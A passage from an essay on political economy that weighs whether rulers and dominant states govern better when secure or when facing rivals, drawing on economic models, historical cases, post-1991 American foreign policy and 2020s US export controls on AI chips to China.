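The first ruler innovates because citizens would probably throw him out if he refused, and the last innovates because he has nothing to fear. Nobody can remove the ruler with an advantage of 0.2 as long as nothing changes, but he blocks the innovation because it would create a 30 percent risk of losing power. His security is harder to measure, since he would look safe to someone counting attempted coups. To behave well, he would need to be safe from the rivals that progress might create as well as from those he already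 has.

A ruler's choice to accept or block an innovation also depends on how much he has to lose. Suppose an innovation would raise a landowning elite's yearly tax income from 100 to 110 but lower its chance of keeping power from 61 to 57 percent. Counting only next year's income, the elite can expect 62.7 with the innovation and 61 without it, so it accepts. Now suppose the elite also gets 100 a year from the labour of serfs, which the innovation would not increase. It can then expect 119.7 with the innovation and 122 without it, so it refuses. Constitutional limits on what people in office can take can therefore help in a second way, by giving them less reason to fear losing office.

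The model contradicts the necessity claim, since the ruler with no advantage adopts the innovation. It only partly supports the sufficiency claim, because a ruler whom nobody can remove lets his country grow but, like every ruler in the model, sets the highest tax he can collect. Either security or strong competition can produce growth, but as in Debs's models, a little more security can make a weak ruler govern worse.

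### Who let the railways in

Acemoglu and Robinson put the nineteenth-century United States at the competitive end of the scale. Its politicians competed for office rather than defending an inherited position, and 56 percent of adult white men voted in the 1828 presidential election. Britain was at the other end. The House of Lords protected its landowners, who gave up power very slowly, so they did not resist industry even though it lowered the value of their land.

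The rulers of Russia and Austria had a lot of power but feared revolution. Russia built only one railway line during the thirty-year reign of Nicholas I, whose officials worried that industry would concentrate rebellious workers in the cities. The Austrian emperor Francis I rejected a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country". These fears were reasonable, since strikes and then the revolution of 1905 followed when Russia did industrialise.

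These cases fit the model well, but Acemoglu and Robinson relied on the history they were trying to explain when they judged how secure each elite was. This problem is clearest with the Ottoman Empire and China, where rulers looked entrenched but still resisted change. Acemoglu and Robinson answered that these rulers were less secure than they seemed, or were secure only while nothing changed. They may be right, but Yarvin explains away tyrants in a similar way. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledged that researchers still needed numerical measures of political competition and of elites' attitudes to technology.

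Germany is a more useful case because the same elite changed its behaviour. Before 1848 the Junkers, the Prussian landed nobility, opposed industry in the east because they feared socialism. From the 1850s they stopped opposing it and formed an alliance with industrialists that protected their political position and later won them tariffs on farm goods. But other conditions changed along with their security. Britain and France were industrialising quickly, and earlier reforms had already reduced what the Junkers could lose.

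### Competition at elections

Elections are the threat that researchers can measure most easily, though an election is a check on a government rather than a rival to it. *Political Competition, Policy and Growth* (Besley, Persson and Sturm, 2010) compares the 48 continental US states by how far the Democrats' average vote share in state-wide races was from 50 percent. Republicans dominated Vermont for over a century. In much of the South, literacy tests and poll taxes kept black people and poor white people from voting, and the Democrats had almost no opposition from the early 1900s until the 1960s.

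In data from 1950 to 2001, a drop in a party's vote share from 80 to 50 percent was associated with a fall in state taxes of about 1 percentage point of income, against an average of 5.7 percent. The share of state spending that went to infrastructure was about 1.5 points higher, against an average of 14.5 percent. In data from 1929 to 2001, the same drop was associated with about 15 percent more income per person in the long run.

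Policy might also affect how people vote, so Besley and colleagues used the Voting Rights Act of 1965, through which the federal government ended the southern voting restrictions. The estimated effects were larger when they counted only the changes in competition linked to those restrictions. However, the act also gave many black southerners the vote. Under selectorate theory, a government that needs more people's support should behave better even if elections are no closer, so part of the improvement may have come from the larger electorate.

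The link between competition and growth also appears between 1880 and 1920, when competition in the South was collapsing. When the South and the rest of the country are measured separately in the later data, competition's effects on growth are similar in size, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out chance.

Some of these policies also may not have served the public. Besley and colleagues counted "right-to-work" laws, which bar employers from requiring workers to join a union, as good for growth, but many union members would disagree. Besley and colleagues themselves note that faster growth can leave some people worse off.

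Nothing in these results suggests that a party governed better once it became unbeatable. The largest changes in policy typically came when the dominant party's share fell below about 75 percent. This pattern is hard to reconcile with the good behaviour of Britain's secure landowners, unless the southern Democrats belong in the middle of Acemoglu and Robinson's scale. They may well, since they were safe only as long as they could keep people from voting. Besley and colleagues accepted that their conclusion could fail where competition makes a country unstable and leaves its leaders looking for quick gains.

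### Do secure autocrats plan ahead?

Defenders of autocracy often argue that elections make governments short-sighted, and point to Singapore's success under Lee Kuan Yew. Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple tested this idea in *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term?* (2025), using data from more than 100 countries between 1960 and 2019. Democracies grew by 2.4 percent a year on average and autocracies by 1.4 percent, but growth rates varied nearly twice as much among autocracies, some of which did very well.

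If these successes came from rulers who cared about their people, some autocracies should also stand out in other ways. Millemaci and colleagues combined six ratings into a score for long-term benevolence. Three cover equality in education, equality in health care, and whether spending goes to public goods or favoured groups. The others cover whether politicians give reasons for their policies, appeal to the common good, and respect counterarguments.

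Depending on the decade, democracies scored between 0.7 and 1.6 standard deviations higher than autocracies, after adjustment for factors such as geography, religion and legal history. A larger share of democracies than of autocracies exceeded any given score. Singapore was the only autocracy among the twenty highest scorers in the 2010s. Millemaci and colleagues concluded that fast growth under autocrats probably came from self-interest, which was also Olson's explanation.

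Three of the six ratings describe public debate, which is close to being part of democracy. The gap remained when the researchers used only the other three, but this narrower score no longer helped predict public investment. They did not claim that democracy caused the gap, because the countries most likely to produce benevolent rulers might also be the most likely to become democracies.

A bigger problem for the question of security is that democracies differ from autocracies mainly in having more checks, and an autocrat may or may not be secure. Syria and Yemen had the lowest scores in the 2010s, when both were fighting civil wars, so someone who believes that rivals make rulers cruel could blame the wars for those scores.

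Comparing autocrats with one another would be fairer, and researchers often use time in office as a sign of security. The results conflict. According to Millemaci and colleagues, Christopher Clague and his co-authors expected autocrats with long tenure to achieve better outcomes, while Richard Jong-A-Pin and Jochen Mierau found that growth gets worse as autocrats age. In *The Dictator Effect*, a paper on Africa and the Near East, van Zanden and Papaioannou argued that dictators become more corrupt the longer they stay, which lowers growth, raises inflation and damages institutions. A later version (2014) gives two reasons: dictators have trouble getting reliable information, and years of winning change their personalities.

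The conflict may come partly from using time in office as the measure, because Olson's theory is about how long a ruler expects to stay in power. Someone who has ruled for thirty years is good at surviving but may be too old to expect many more years in power. Long-serving rulers are also a selected group, since good policies may have kept some of them in power and terror may have kept others.

Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken avoided some of these problems by studying leaders who died in office. Growth changed after autocrats died but not after democratic leaders did. This is good evidence that individual autocrats matter, but not that they rule better when they are secure. Timothy Besley and Marta Reynal-Querol came closer to testing Olson's point about heirs. They found some evidence of faster growth under hereditary leaders, but only where the executive faced few constraints. Having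 an heir may therefore partly substitute for checks on a ruler, though only 6.4 percent of the leaders in their data were hereditary.

An episode in colonial New England comes closer to an experiment. In 1686 the English crown put Massachusetts and its neighbours under a government with no elected assembly. The first president, Joseph Dudley, belonged to a leading local family. His government supported a private bank that planned to lend paper money against people's land, and Dudley was one of the bank's directors. That December Edmund Andros, a soldier sent from England, took over with nearly the same powers. He declared everyone's title to land invalid, and the bank's backers gave up the plan.

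Goldberg and Milchtaich (2013), in *Property Rights Under Administrator-Dictators*, attribute the contrast to how each man expected his power to end. Dudley was president for only a few months but could expect to remain one of the colony's leaders for life. Andros could expect to rule for a few years and then be recalled. In their model, a ruler whose expected remaining time stays the same from year to year may never confiscate anything, even if that time is short, while a ruler with a deadline confiscates everything at once.

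If everyone knows when a ruler will leave power, he may start seizing what he can well before then. People expect him to do so in his final year, so they stop investing the year before. He then has no reason to wait until the final year, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year.

Neither Andros nor Dudley had to worry much about a coup, because England would have sent troops against a local revolt. Andros therefore plundered without a serious local rival, but his superiors in England slowed him down. Merchants had once got him recalled from New York, and he prosecuted leading landowners only after the king had sent him a new commission that did not criticise his land policy. But this compares two men who also differed in other ways. Dudley had money in a bank that depended on secure land titles, while Andros was an outsider with friends to reward.

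### Fear of revolution

Austria's rulers responded to the fear of revolution in opposite ways. Before 1848 they tried to keep out the industry that might produce revolutionaries. After the revolution of 1848 they freed the peasants and promoted industry. This may be because blocking progress makes sense only while a ruler can still prevent the threat from forming.

Threats made China's Qing dynasty behave worse in some ways and better in others. It limited foreign business, including mining and railways, but it also stored vast quantities of grain to hand out when harvests failed, because hungry people might rebel.

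Governments usually respond to protest with force, a pattern the political scientist Christian Davenport called the "law of coercive responsiveness" in a 2007 review of research on repression. The effect of repression on later protest is much less consistent. Cause and effect are hard to separate because repression can provoke the protests that seem to explain it. A frightened government may also arrest organisers before anyone protests, so that it appears to face no threat.

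Fear can also lead rulers to reform. In *Reforming to Survive*, the political scientists Magnus Rasmussen and Carl Henrik Knutsen studied how governments responded after the Bolsheviks took power in Russia in 1917. In Norwegian archives, they found that the country's elites took the danger of revolution seriously and brought labour representatives into policymaking. They then compared countries, using representation at the Communist International's founding meeting in 1919 as a sign of how serious the threat was. Countries under greater threat did more to shorten working hours and expand social programmes, and some differences lasted for decades.

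These results count against the idea that threatened rulers only repress. But a labour movement strong enough to frighten the government might also have won shorter hours through strikes and elections. Reform and repression can go together. Germany's chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, banned socialist organisations in 1878 and introduced health, accident and old-age insurance for workers in the 1880s.

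A ruler may fear gradual democratisation more than a sudden uprising. Park (2024), in *A Theory of Developmental Dictatorship*, models a dictator whose investments create an educated middle class that wants democracy. He invests while the country is poor and the middle class is small, then invests more slowly as the threat grows. A dictator who looks further ahead stops at a lower level of development, contrary to Olson's theory. If the middle class were no threat and investment paid well, he would keep investing.

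The paper's examples include the South Korean dictator Park Chung-hee, who pursued efficiency in his early years. After he changed the constitution in 1972 to secure a long rule, his government performed worse and used its intelligence services against citizens. He did not feel safe from his own people, even with a legal right to stay in office.

### Rivals within the elite

Dictators usually lose power to members of their own regimes, as Debs pointed out, and this threat has the fewest good effects. In the 1790s the Ottoman sultan Selim III began reforming the army, taxation and the economy. Judges, big landowners and the janissaries, an elite military corps, saw the reforms as a threat and deposed him in 1807. They wanted to keep what they had, not to govern better than he did, and later sultans could see what happened to reformers.

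Goldberg and Milchtaich describe the economist Stephen Haber's argument that dictators may also confiscate opponents' property to prevent coups, which makes everyone else's property less safe too. This supports the view that rivals make rulers behave worse, at least where a challenger needs only a few supporters.

But the link between plots and bad government is weak evidence about which causes the other. A ruler who wrecks the economy gives his generals a reason to remove him, and coups are more common in poor countries. Growth may also protect a ruler by giving him more money to buy off his opponents, which is the reverse of the political replacement effect.

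### Foreign enemies

A foreign threat can lead a ruler to accept innovation, because a backward country is easier to conquer. Without such a threat, the ruler in the table with an advantage of 0.1 blocks the innovation. Now suppose a foreign power might invade, and his chance of avoiding conquest is 80 percent without the innovation and 88 percent with it. Blocking is worth 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56, and innovating is worth 1.1 × 0.6 × 0.88, or about 0.58, so he allows the innovation. The ruler with an advantage of 0.2 still blocks it, because allowing it would mean giving up complete safety at home.

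Acemoglu and Robinson cite Russia, which freed its serfs and began building railways on a large scale after losing the Crimean War in 1856. Their paper offers two explanations. The defeat showed that Russia was vulnerable to foreign powers, but it probably also weakened the monarchy at home, so it is hard to tell which threat mattered more. Japan is a clearer case. Its rulers had severely limited foreign trade, but they began to industrialise after American warships arrived in Tokyo Bay in 1853. China attempted a similar modernisation after losing the Opium War in 1842, but largely failed to industrialise.

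Foreign danger gives rulers a reason to make their countries strong, which is not the same as serving the public. Japan's new leaders kept industry in the hands of a few families close to the government and adopted a constitution that gave the military sweeping powers. In the early nineteenth century, Prussia's government was mainly interested in industries useful in war. A ruler who fears invasion will support whatever he thinks wins wars. In the nineteenth century that included railways, factories and freeing the serfs, but also conscription and heavier taxes.

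## What changed when the United States lost its main rival in 1991

The breakup of the Soviet Union in December 1991 left the United States far stronger than any other state. Its elections, courts and Congress stayed as they were, so comparing American conduct before and after that date is a fairly good way to see how having a rival affects that conduct. If security makes an authority serve the public better, the United States should have treated people better once its rival was gone. Waltz expected American policy to become more erratic.

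### What the United States did while it had a rival

The Cold War gave the United States a reason to care who governed distant countries, and its Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) often helped decide who did. In *Commercial Imperialism?*, Berger, Easterly and colleagues (2013) used histories based on declassified documents to identify leaders whom the CIA installed or kept in power between 1947 and 1989. They found such leaders in 51 of 166 countries, where they typically ruled for 21 years. For Chile, the count includes Eduardo Frei's elected government in the 1960s and Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship after 1973, but not Salvador Allende's government between them.

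They then compared each country's trade in years with and without a CIA-backed leader, adjusting for income, trade agreements and worldwide changes. With such a leader, a country imported roughly 30 percent more from the United States, while its total imports hardly changed. For example, a country that had bought 100 million dollars' worth of goods from the United States and 400 million from elsewhere would buy about 130 million and 370 million. Countries with CIA-backed leaders did not export more to the United States.

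The increase was largest in goods that American firms were relatively bad at producing, and close to zero in countries where the government was a small part of the economy. Both patterns suggest that leaders spent public money on American products that their countries would otherwise have bought elsewhere. American aid and loans account for at most 16 percent of the increase.

This is bad conduct by a contested authority, as the necessity claim predicts. But Berger and colleagues think American firms probably lobbied for the sales, and firms have the same reason to lobby when their government has no rival. The data end in 1989 because most later CIA records are still secret, so nobody can use the data to check whether the practice stopped.

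### Why a secure power might prefer elections

*Democracy, Development, and the International System* (Boix 2011) explains why losing a rival might improve a democratic power's behaviour. A free election in a poor, divided country can end in a revolution that brings a hostile government to power. During the Cold War that government could join the Soviet side, but afterwards it had no other great power to join.

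Suppose a friendly democracy is worth 10 to Washington, a friendly dictator is worth 4, and elections have a 20 percent chance of producing a hostile government. If a hostile government is worth −50, the expected value of elections is −2, so Washington backs the dictator. If it is worth −5, the expected value of elections is 7, so Washington prefers them.

Boix tested the theory on sovereign states from 1820 to 2000, scoring each country's democracy from 0 to 1. Countries tend to become more democratic as they grow richer, and he examined whether the strength of this tendency depends on which great powers exist and how they ally. His estimates imply the following short-run effects.

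| International order | Period | Change in democracy score when income doubles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All great powers are democratic | 1918–1932 and 1991–2000 | +0.12 |
| Democratic and authoritarian blocs compete | 1933–1990 | +0.07 |
| Alliances mix both kinds of state | 1849–1917 | +0.06 |
| Authoritarian powers dominate | Up to 1848 | −0.02 |

From 1960 to 1990, between 30 and 40 percent of countries were democracies. By 2000, almost two thirds were. The effect of alliances with the United States also changed. Democracies allied with it were generally less likely to collapse than other democracies, but during the Cold War the alliance made collapse more likely.

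These results are some of the best evidence that the United States behaved better without a rival, but they measure what happened in other countries, not American conduct. Soviet control lowered a country's score by almost 0.2. When Poland and Hungary became democratic, the main change was that Moscow had stopped preventing it. Boix's most favourable category also includes the years from 1918 to 1932, when there were several democratic great powers and none dominated the others. The cause may have been the absence of authoritarian great powers rather than the absence of rivals.

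The last row of the table is evidence against the sufficiency claim. Russia, Austria and Prussia formed the Holy Alliance after Napoleon's defeat and had no liberal rival willing to resist them on the continent. Secure in that position, they crushed liberal revolts in Naples, Piedmont and elsewhere. Like Waltz, Boix expects a great power without rivals to follow its own preferences, so the effect on everyone else depends on those preferences. Even a democratic power may prefer a dictator where it expects elections to go badly. After 1991 the United States kept supporting most of the authoritarian governments in the Middle East.

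### Dictators lose their other sponsor

Foreign aid shows more directly how Western governments used their new position. Suppose Western donors give a dictator 100 million dollars a year and threaten to stop unless he holds elections. Refusing costs him 10 million if Moscow would replace the other 90 million, but the full 100 million once Moscow has stopped paying. He also has more reason to believe the threat, because the donors no longer fear losing him to Moscow.

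Dunning (2004), in *Conditioning the Effects of Aid*, reanalysed an earlier study of sub-Saharan Africa between 1975 and 1997, which had found that aid had a small positive effect on democracy. He found that the effect appeared only after the Cold War. *Aid Is Not Oil* (2015) found a similar break in data from 1973 to 2010. During the Cold War, authoritarian governments that received more aid were less likely to give way to democracy, but on average this link disappeared afterwards. It persisted for governments of particular strategic importance, which could still use aid to hold off change.

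Egypt shows how much that exception can matter. In 2013 the army overthrew the elected president, Mohamed Morsi. American law required the government to cut off most aid if it judged this to be a coup, but the Obama administration declined to make that judgement and withheld only part of the military aid.

Elsewhere, soldiers who seized power faced more pressure to hold elections. Marinov and Goemans found in *Coups and Democracy* (2014) that the vast majority of successful coups before 1991 installed lasting rule, while competitive elections followed most of those after 1991. The countries that depended most on Western aid were the first to hold such elections. In Niger, General Salou Djibo took power in 2010 and held elections, but only after securing immunity for himself and his fellow plotters.

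Coups also became rarer. Before 1991, a general could seize power and keep it. Goemans (2014), in *A coup for democracy?*, argued that having to hold an election soon afterwards made coups worthwhile for fewer plotters. If policies range from 0 to 100, with the ruler at 30 and the typical voter at 50, an election would move policy from 30 to 50. A general who favours 45 is 15 points from the ruler's policy but only 5 from the voter's, so he still gains from a coup. A general who favours 32 is 2 points from the ruler's policy and 18 from the voter's, so he doesn't attempt one.

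The fall in coups fits this account well, but the European Union promoted the rule about elections before the United States did. The lack of another sponsor also gave donors power over much more than elections. African governments that could no longer play one donor against another found it harder to refuse their lenders' economic programmes, even if their newly enfranchised voters opposed those programmes.

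### More wars with weaker states

However, the United States was at war more of the time as the only great power than great powers had been in earlier periods. Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured*, counted the years in which great powers fought wars against other states. They were at war 18 percent of the time between 1816 and 1945, and 16 percent during the Cold War. From 1990 to 2011, the United States was at war for 13 of 22 years, or 59 percent.

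This comparison exaggerates the change in American behaviour because its Cold War figure averages the United States with the Soviet Union, which fought fewer such wars. The United States fought in Korea from 1950 to 1953 and in Vietnam from 1965 to 1973, then in Kuwait in 1991, Kosovo in 1999, Afghanistan from 2001 and Iraq from 2003. The comparison also changes if the unipolar period is divided at 2001.

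| Period | American years at war | Share of the period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1946–1989 | 13 of 44 | 30% |
| 1990–2000 | 2 of 11 | 18% |
| 2001–2011 | 11 of 11 | 100% |

In its first decade without a rival, the United States spent a smaller share of its time in major wars than it had during the Cold War. That share rose after al-Qaeda's attacks of September 2001. The attacks were partly connected to American dominance, since one of Osama bin Laden's grievances was that American troops had stayed in Saudi Arabia after the 1991 Gulf War. But a state with a strong rival might also have invaded Afghanistan in response.

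Counts of smaller operations show a rise that is harder to attribute to two long wars. *Introducing the Military Intervention Project* (Kushi and Toft, 2023) describes a dataset that covers threats and displays of force as well as fighting. Responsible Statecraft (2022) reports that the dataset includes 392 American interventions between 1776 and 2019. About half took place from 1950 onwards, and more than a quarter after the Cold War. These shares imply at least 3.4 interventions a year after 1990, compared with at most about 2.4 a year between 1950 and 1990.

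In *Unipolarity and the increasing frequency of US military intervention*, Hägerdal, Kushi and Toft (2025) tested whether this difference could be part of an existing pattern. Their statistical models controlled for earlier interventions and other likely causes, and still showed a significant increase after 1990. This is the most direct test of the before-and-after question, but it measures how often the United States intervened, so a warship sent as a warning counts the same as a full invasion. It also does not separate interventions that protected people from those that harmed them.

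Monteiro attributes the wars to the lack of another great power to protect small states. During the Cold War, attacking a Soviet ally risked a confrontation with the Soviet Union. Without such a sponsor, a small state that distrusts the United States may try to arm itself, and the United States may attack before it succeeds. In Monteiro's account, this danger exists even when the dominant state only wants to keep things as they are, because other states cannot be sure that it always will.

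The political scientist William Wohlforth expected unipolarity to be peaceful. He argued that no state would risk war with the United States for world leadership, and that American power would discourage other strong states from fighting one another. Monteiro accepted that great powers cannot fight each other when there is only one, but he thought Wohlforth gave too little attention to wars with weak states. Terhalle (2011), in *Is Unipolarity Peaceful?*, replied that Monteiro neglected domestic politics and made unipolarity look more dangerous than it is.

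A count of years at war leaves out Wohlforth's strongest point, which is that the Soviet collapse greatly reduced the danger of nuclear war for a time. Such a war between the two superpowers might have destroyed much of the world. Their rivalry restrained the United States in some places, but it also drew the country into the wars in Korea and Vietnam, each of which killed more people than the American wars of the 1990s combined.

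### The invasion of Iraq

In March 2003 the United States led an invasion of Iraq. The UN Charter allows a state to use force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. The American and British governments had sought a resolution to support the invasion, but gave up when they could not win enough votes. They claimed that earlier resolutions already authorised it, but many other governments disagreed. The main stated reason for the war was Iraq's supposed programmes for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but inspectors later found no stockpiles of such weapons.

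The United States clearly failed the test of obeying rules that go against its interests when it invaded Iraq in 2003. Iraq Body Count, which compiles mainly press reports, recorded more than 100,000 civilian deaths from violence by the end of 2011. France and Russia opposed the invasion but could not stop it. Iraq had signed a friendship treaty with the Soviet Union in 1972 and bought many of its weapons there, so the same invasion twenty years earlier would have carried a much greater risk of a superpower conflict.

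During the Cold War, having a rival did not guarantee that the United States followed the rules either. It invaded Grenada in 1983, in addition to its actions in Nicaragua and Panama, which Waltz described. The Loop's *Why regime-change wars return when world order is in transition* attributes such wars to the weakening of an existing order, as states look for new alliances and advantages. This explanation does not fit the Iraq war very well, since American dominance was near its height in 2003.

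American leaders often wanted international approval for their interventions. *Why seek international organisation approval under unipolarity?* draws on interviews with senior policymakers and finds that this was more because they were concerned about Congress than because they feared other states would retaliate in trade or diplomacy. If so, Congress was still restraining American conduct abroad after the foreign rival had gone. The restraint was weak in the case of Iraq, because Congress had authorised the use of force in October 2002.

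### Neglect, then the AIDS programme

Without a rival, the United States also had less reason to aid poor countries. American aid fell from about 0.2 percent of national income in 1990 to about 0.1 percent in 1997. Western aid to sub-Saharan Africa declined too, as donors lost interest in governments they had supported against the Soviet Union. Some of that aid had done the public little good. In Zaire, the United States had long backed Mobutu Sese Seko, who enriched himself while the country fell apart, and the cuts hurt him more than they hurt the people he ruled.

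American neglect could be deadly, however. After American soldiers died in Somalia in 1993, the United States withdrew its troops and largely disengaged from Africa. During the Rwandan genocide of 1994, it resisted proposals for a stronger UN force. A Soviet rival might not have changed that decision, but the lack of one gave the United States no new reason to help.

Western aid to 48 countries in sub-Saharan Africa later recovered, from an average of less than 70 dollars per person in 1997 to more than 115 dollars in 2008. Part of the increase came from the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR), which George W. Bush announced in January 2003, two months before the invasion of Iraq. PEPFAR paid for HIV drugs, testing and prevention, mainly in Africa. By September 2014 it was supporting treatment for 7.7 million people.

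The US State Department credits PEPFAR with saving about 26 million lives since it began. That total includes the years after 2014 and depends on a model of how many people would have died without the programme. A narrower study by Eran Bendavid and colleagues in 2012 compared adult death rates in nine African countries where PEPFAR concentrated its work with those in 18 others. They estimated that the programme had prevented about 740,000 deaths between 2004 and 2008. Even this lower figure, which covers only the programme's early years, makes PEPFAR one of the clearest benefits any dominant state has given to foreigners.

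PEPFAR's connection with the lack of a rival is much less clear. Effective combinations of HIV drugs did not exist until the mid-1990s, and generic versions had only recently made them cheap enough for a programme of this size, so the United States could not have created PEPFAR during the Cold War. American religious groups and AIDS activists also campaigned for action. Rivalry had not prevented earlier achievements in public health. The Soviet Union proposed a worldwide campaign against smallpox in 1958, the United States later gave it substantial support, and the two countries, working with many others, had eradicated the disease by 1980.

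### How much did the missing rival explain?

Several other changes could explain the improvement in support for democracy. The latest wave of new democracies began in southern Europe in the 1970s, well before the Soviet collapse. Boix points out that the United States supported democracy in South Korea and Taiwan in the late 1980s, while it still had a rival, when both had become rich enough for elections to look safe. These cases count against the claim that a power must be unchallenged before it will support democracy.

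Democracy may also have spread because countries followed their neighbours' example. When Boix controlled for the share of democracies on each continent, the estimated effect of some international orders on moves towards democracy fell by about a third. Globalisation is another possible cause, since trade might encourage governments to open up politically. Boix found that average tariffs had no significant effect on democracy, and including them did not change his main results. But trade could still have helped by making countries richer, or great powers could have offered trade in exchange for reform.

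It is also unclear how much any leading state can do. Bussmann and Oneal (2007), in *Do Hegemons Distribute Private Goods?*, tested whether the leading state could reward its friends. Countries with alliances similar to its own were no safer from attack and their economies grew no faster, though they were more likely to win defensive wars. The United States may therefore deserve less credit for the spread of democracy, and less blame for its failures, than theories of hegemony imply, though it is more clearly responsible for the invasions it chose to launch.

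The largest difficulty is that modern history has had only one unipolar period. Monteiro thought it too short to test theories about the structure of international politics, and he offered his examples as illustrations. If one attack and one president shaped American policy after 2001 more than the lack of a rival did, a second dominant state might behave differently.

### Citizens and foreigners

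The end of the rivalry saved American citizens money. Defence spending fell from about 5 percent of national output in 1990 to about 3 percent in 2000, before the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq pushed it up again. Around 4,500 American service members died in Iraq, compared with about 58,000 in Vietnam. The people who lived where the United States fought the later wars suffered much more than Americans did.

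But having a rival had also helped some Americans. In *Cold War Civil Rights* (2000), the legal historian Mary Dudziak argued that Soviet competition pushed the federal government to act against racial segregation. Soviet propaganda drew attention to lynchings and segregated schools, and American diplomats worried about losing support in newly independent countries in Asia and Africa. Before the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the Justice Department told the court that discrimination was damaging foreign relations.

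Rivalry with the Soviet Union was one of several causes of the civil rights reforms. Black Americans organised, went to court and risked their lives for them, and without those efforts the government would have faced much less pressure to act. The rivalry also encouraged officials to treat some civil rights leaders as communist sympathisers. The protections that Congress and the courts had established outlasted the Soviet Union, which suggests that a rival may help create a check on power that remains after the rival is gone.

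American conduct towards foreigners improved most in countries whose governments needed Western money and had little strategic value, because donors could then insist on elections. It worsened most towards people in weak states that the United States regarded as threats. Neither group could vote in American elections, and both depended on what American voters and politicians were willing to support. For example, Congress authorised the war in Iraq in October 2002 and approved PEPFAR, a programme to fight AIDS abroad, in May 2003.

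## What changed when rivals to the United States rose again

The American lead over other states shrank gradually. In 2014 Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine, and China's economy overtook the American one by International Monetary Fund estimates adjusted for price differences. In *The Predatory Hegemon*, the political scientist Stephen Walt (2026) put China's share of world goods exports at roughly 15 percent and the American share at 8 percent. He thinks there are now several great powers, although the United States still has the strongest armed forces.

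If an authority serves the public only when it is secure, the United States should have become more self-serving as these rivals grew stronger. This test is less precise than the one for 1991, because the rivals rose gradually and American dominance has no clear end date.

### Control of a network's hubs

While it had no serious rival, the United States acquired a form of power that does not depend on armies. Farrell and Newman (2019) explain in *Weaponized Interdependence* that money, data and goods travel through networks that grow around a few hubs, because new users gain most by joining where everyone else already is. A government with legal authority over a hub can collect the information that passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, and cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect.

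Dollar payments are an example. Suppose a Turkish company pays a Brazilian one in dollars for steel. Both companies' banks usually keep their dollars at banks in New York, so the money moves between two New York accounts and American law covers the sale, even though it has no other connection to the United States. The US government can forbid the New York banks to handle payments for anyone it names, and it can threaten to shut any foreign bank that deals with that person out of the dollar system. A European bank that earns 1 million euros a year from Iranian customers and 100 million from its dollar business will drop the Iranian customers, whatever its own government wants.

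Banks also need a way to tell each other whom to pay. Most of them use SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium, which by 2016 connected about 11,000 institutions and carried more than 6.5 billion messages a year. In 1992 an international body that fights money laundering asked SWIFT for access to its records, and SWIFT refused. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury issued legally binding demands for the data, which SWIFT found hard to resist because it kept a copy in Virginia. In 2012 American and European sanctions forced SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks, and the promise to reconnect them became a key part of the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme.

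The United States therefore first used both effects when no other great power could seriously threaten it. Many governments shared its aims. European leaders publicly protested the surveillance, but Farrell and Newman report that most quietly accepted it as long as they received some of the intelligence. In 2018, however, the United States abandoned the nuclear agreement and threatened new sanctions, and SWIFT cut off major Iranian banks again despite European opposition. China and Russia had become stronger by then, but their rise does little to explain a dispute about Iran.

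American law let the government make internet companies hand over data but gave it few ways to make them cut off other countries. The government also did not want to undermine its own campaign for an open internet. This suggests that domestic law restrained the United States even when no foreign rival did.

### Advanced chips

The clearest response to a rival came in October 2022, when the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced computing chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set out and updated the rules. The supply chain is a chokepoint because very few companies can design the best AI chips or make the machines that produce them. American rules apply to factories in other countries because those factories use American technology.

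In January 2025, a week before President Joe Biden left office, his administration went much further and required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025). The rule exempted some close allies from most limits but restricted sales to other friendly countries, including Poland and Switzerland. Donald Trump's administration decided not to enforce the limits on countries. It kept the licence requirement for companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

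The Trump administration kept changing its policy on chip sales to China. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip designed to meet the American limits, and three months later it allowed them again. After meeting the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, Trump said he would also permit sales of the more powerful H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January 2026. Exporters had to show that the sales would not make American customers wait longer for their chips, and a laboratory in the United States had to test each shipment. They could send China and Macau at most half as many chips of each type as they had shipped to American customers. The chips travelled through the United States, which let the government collect a 25 percent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia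 halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

From December 2025 to May 2026, the US administration approved exports of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies. Companies had applied to ship 3.4 million to China. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) attributes both figures to a congressional committee. Few of the Nvidia H200s had arrived by July, and Beijing was also limiting deliveries through its own import licences. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending in October. In November it said it had stopped shipping them and had no plans to resume, as Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports.

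That month the Commerce Department also tried to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips in other countries. Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) describes a rule that makes overseas data centres identify their users if they serve companies from China and several other countries. The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because they might be diverted.

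The 2022 controls and the extra licence requirements for these five countries support the necessity claim. Rivalry with China led the United States to withhold a useful technology from people who had no part in the dispute. The H200 sales fit the claim less well, because a government acting mainly out of fear would be unlikely to sell its rival such powerful chips for a share of the price.

### Tariffs and the end of the aid agency

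In April 2025 Trump used a law meant for emergencies to announce tariffs on imports from nearly every country, including allies as well as rivals. That July the European Union, hoping Trump would keep supporting Ukraine, accepted a trade deal that Walt considers one-sided. Japan and South Korea promised to invest hundreds of billions of dollars in the United States in return for lower rates. Trump also put a 40 percent tariff on Brazil to press its government to pardon a former president who was his ally, but it refused.

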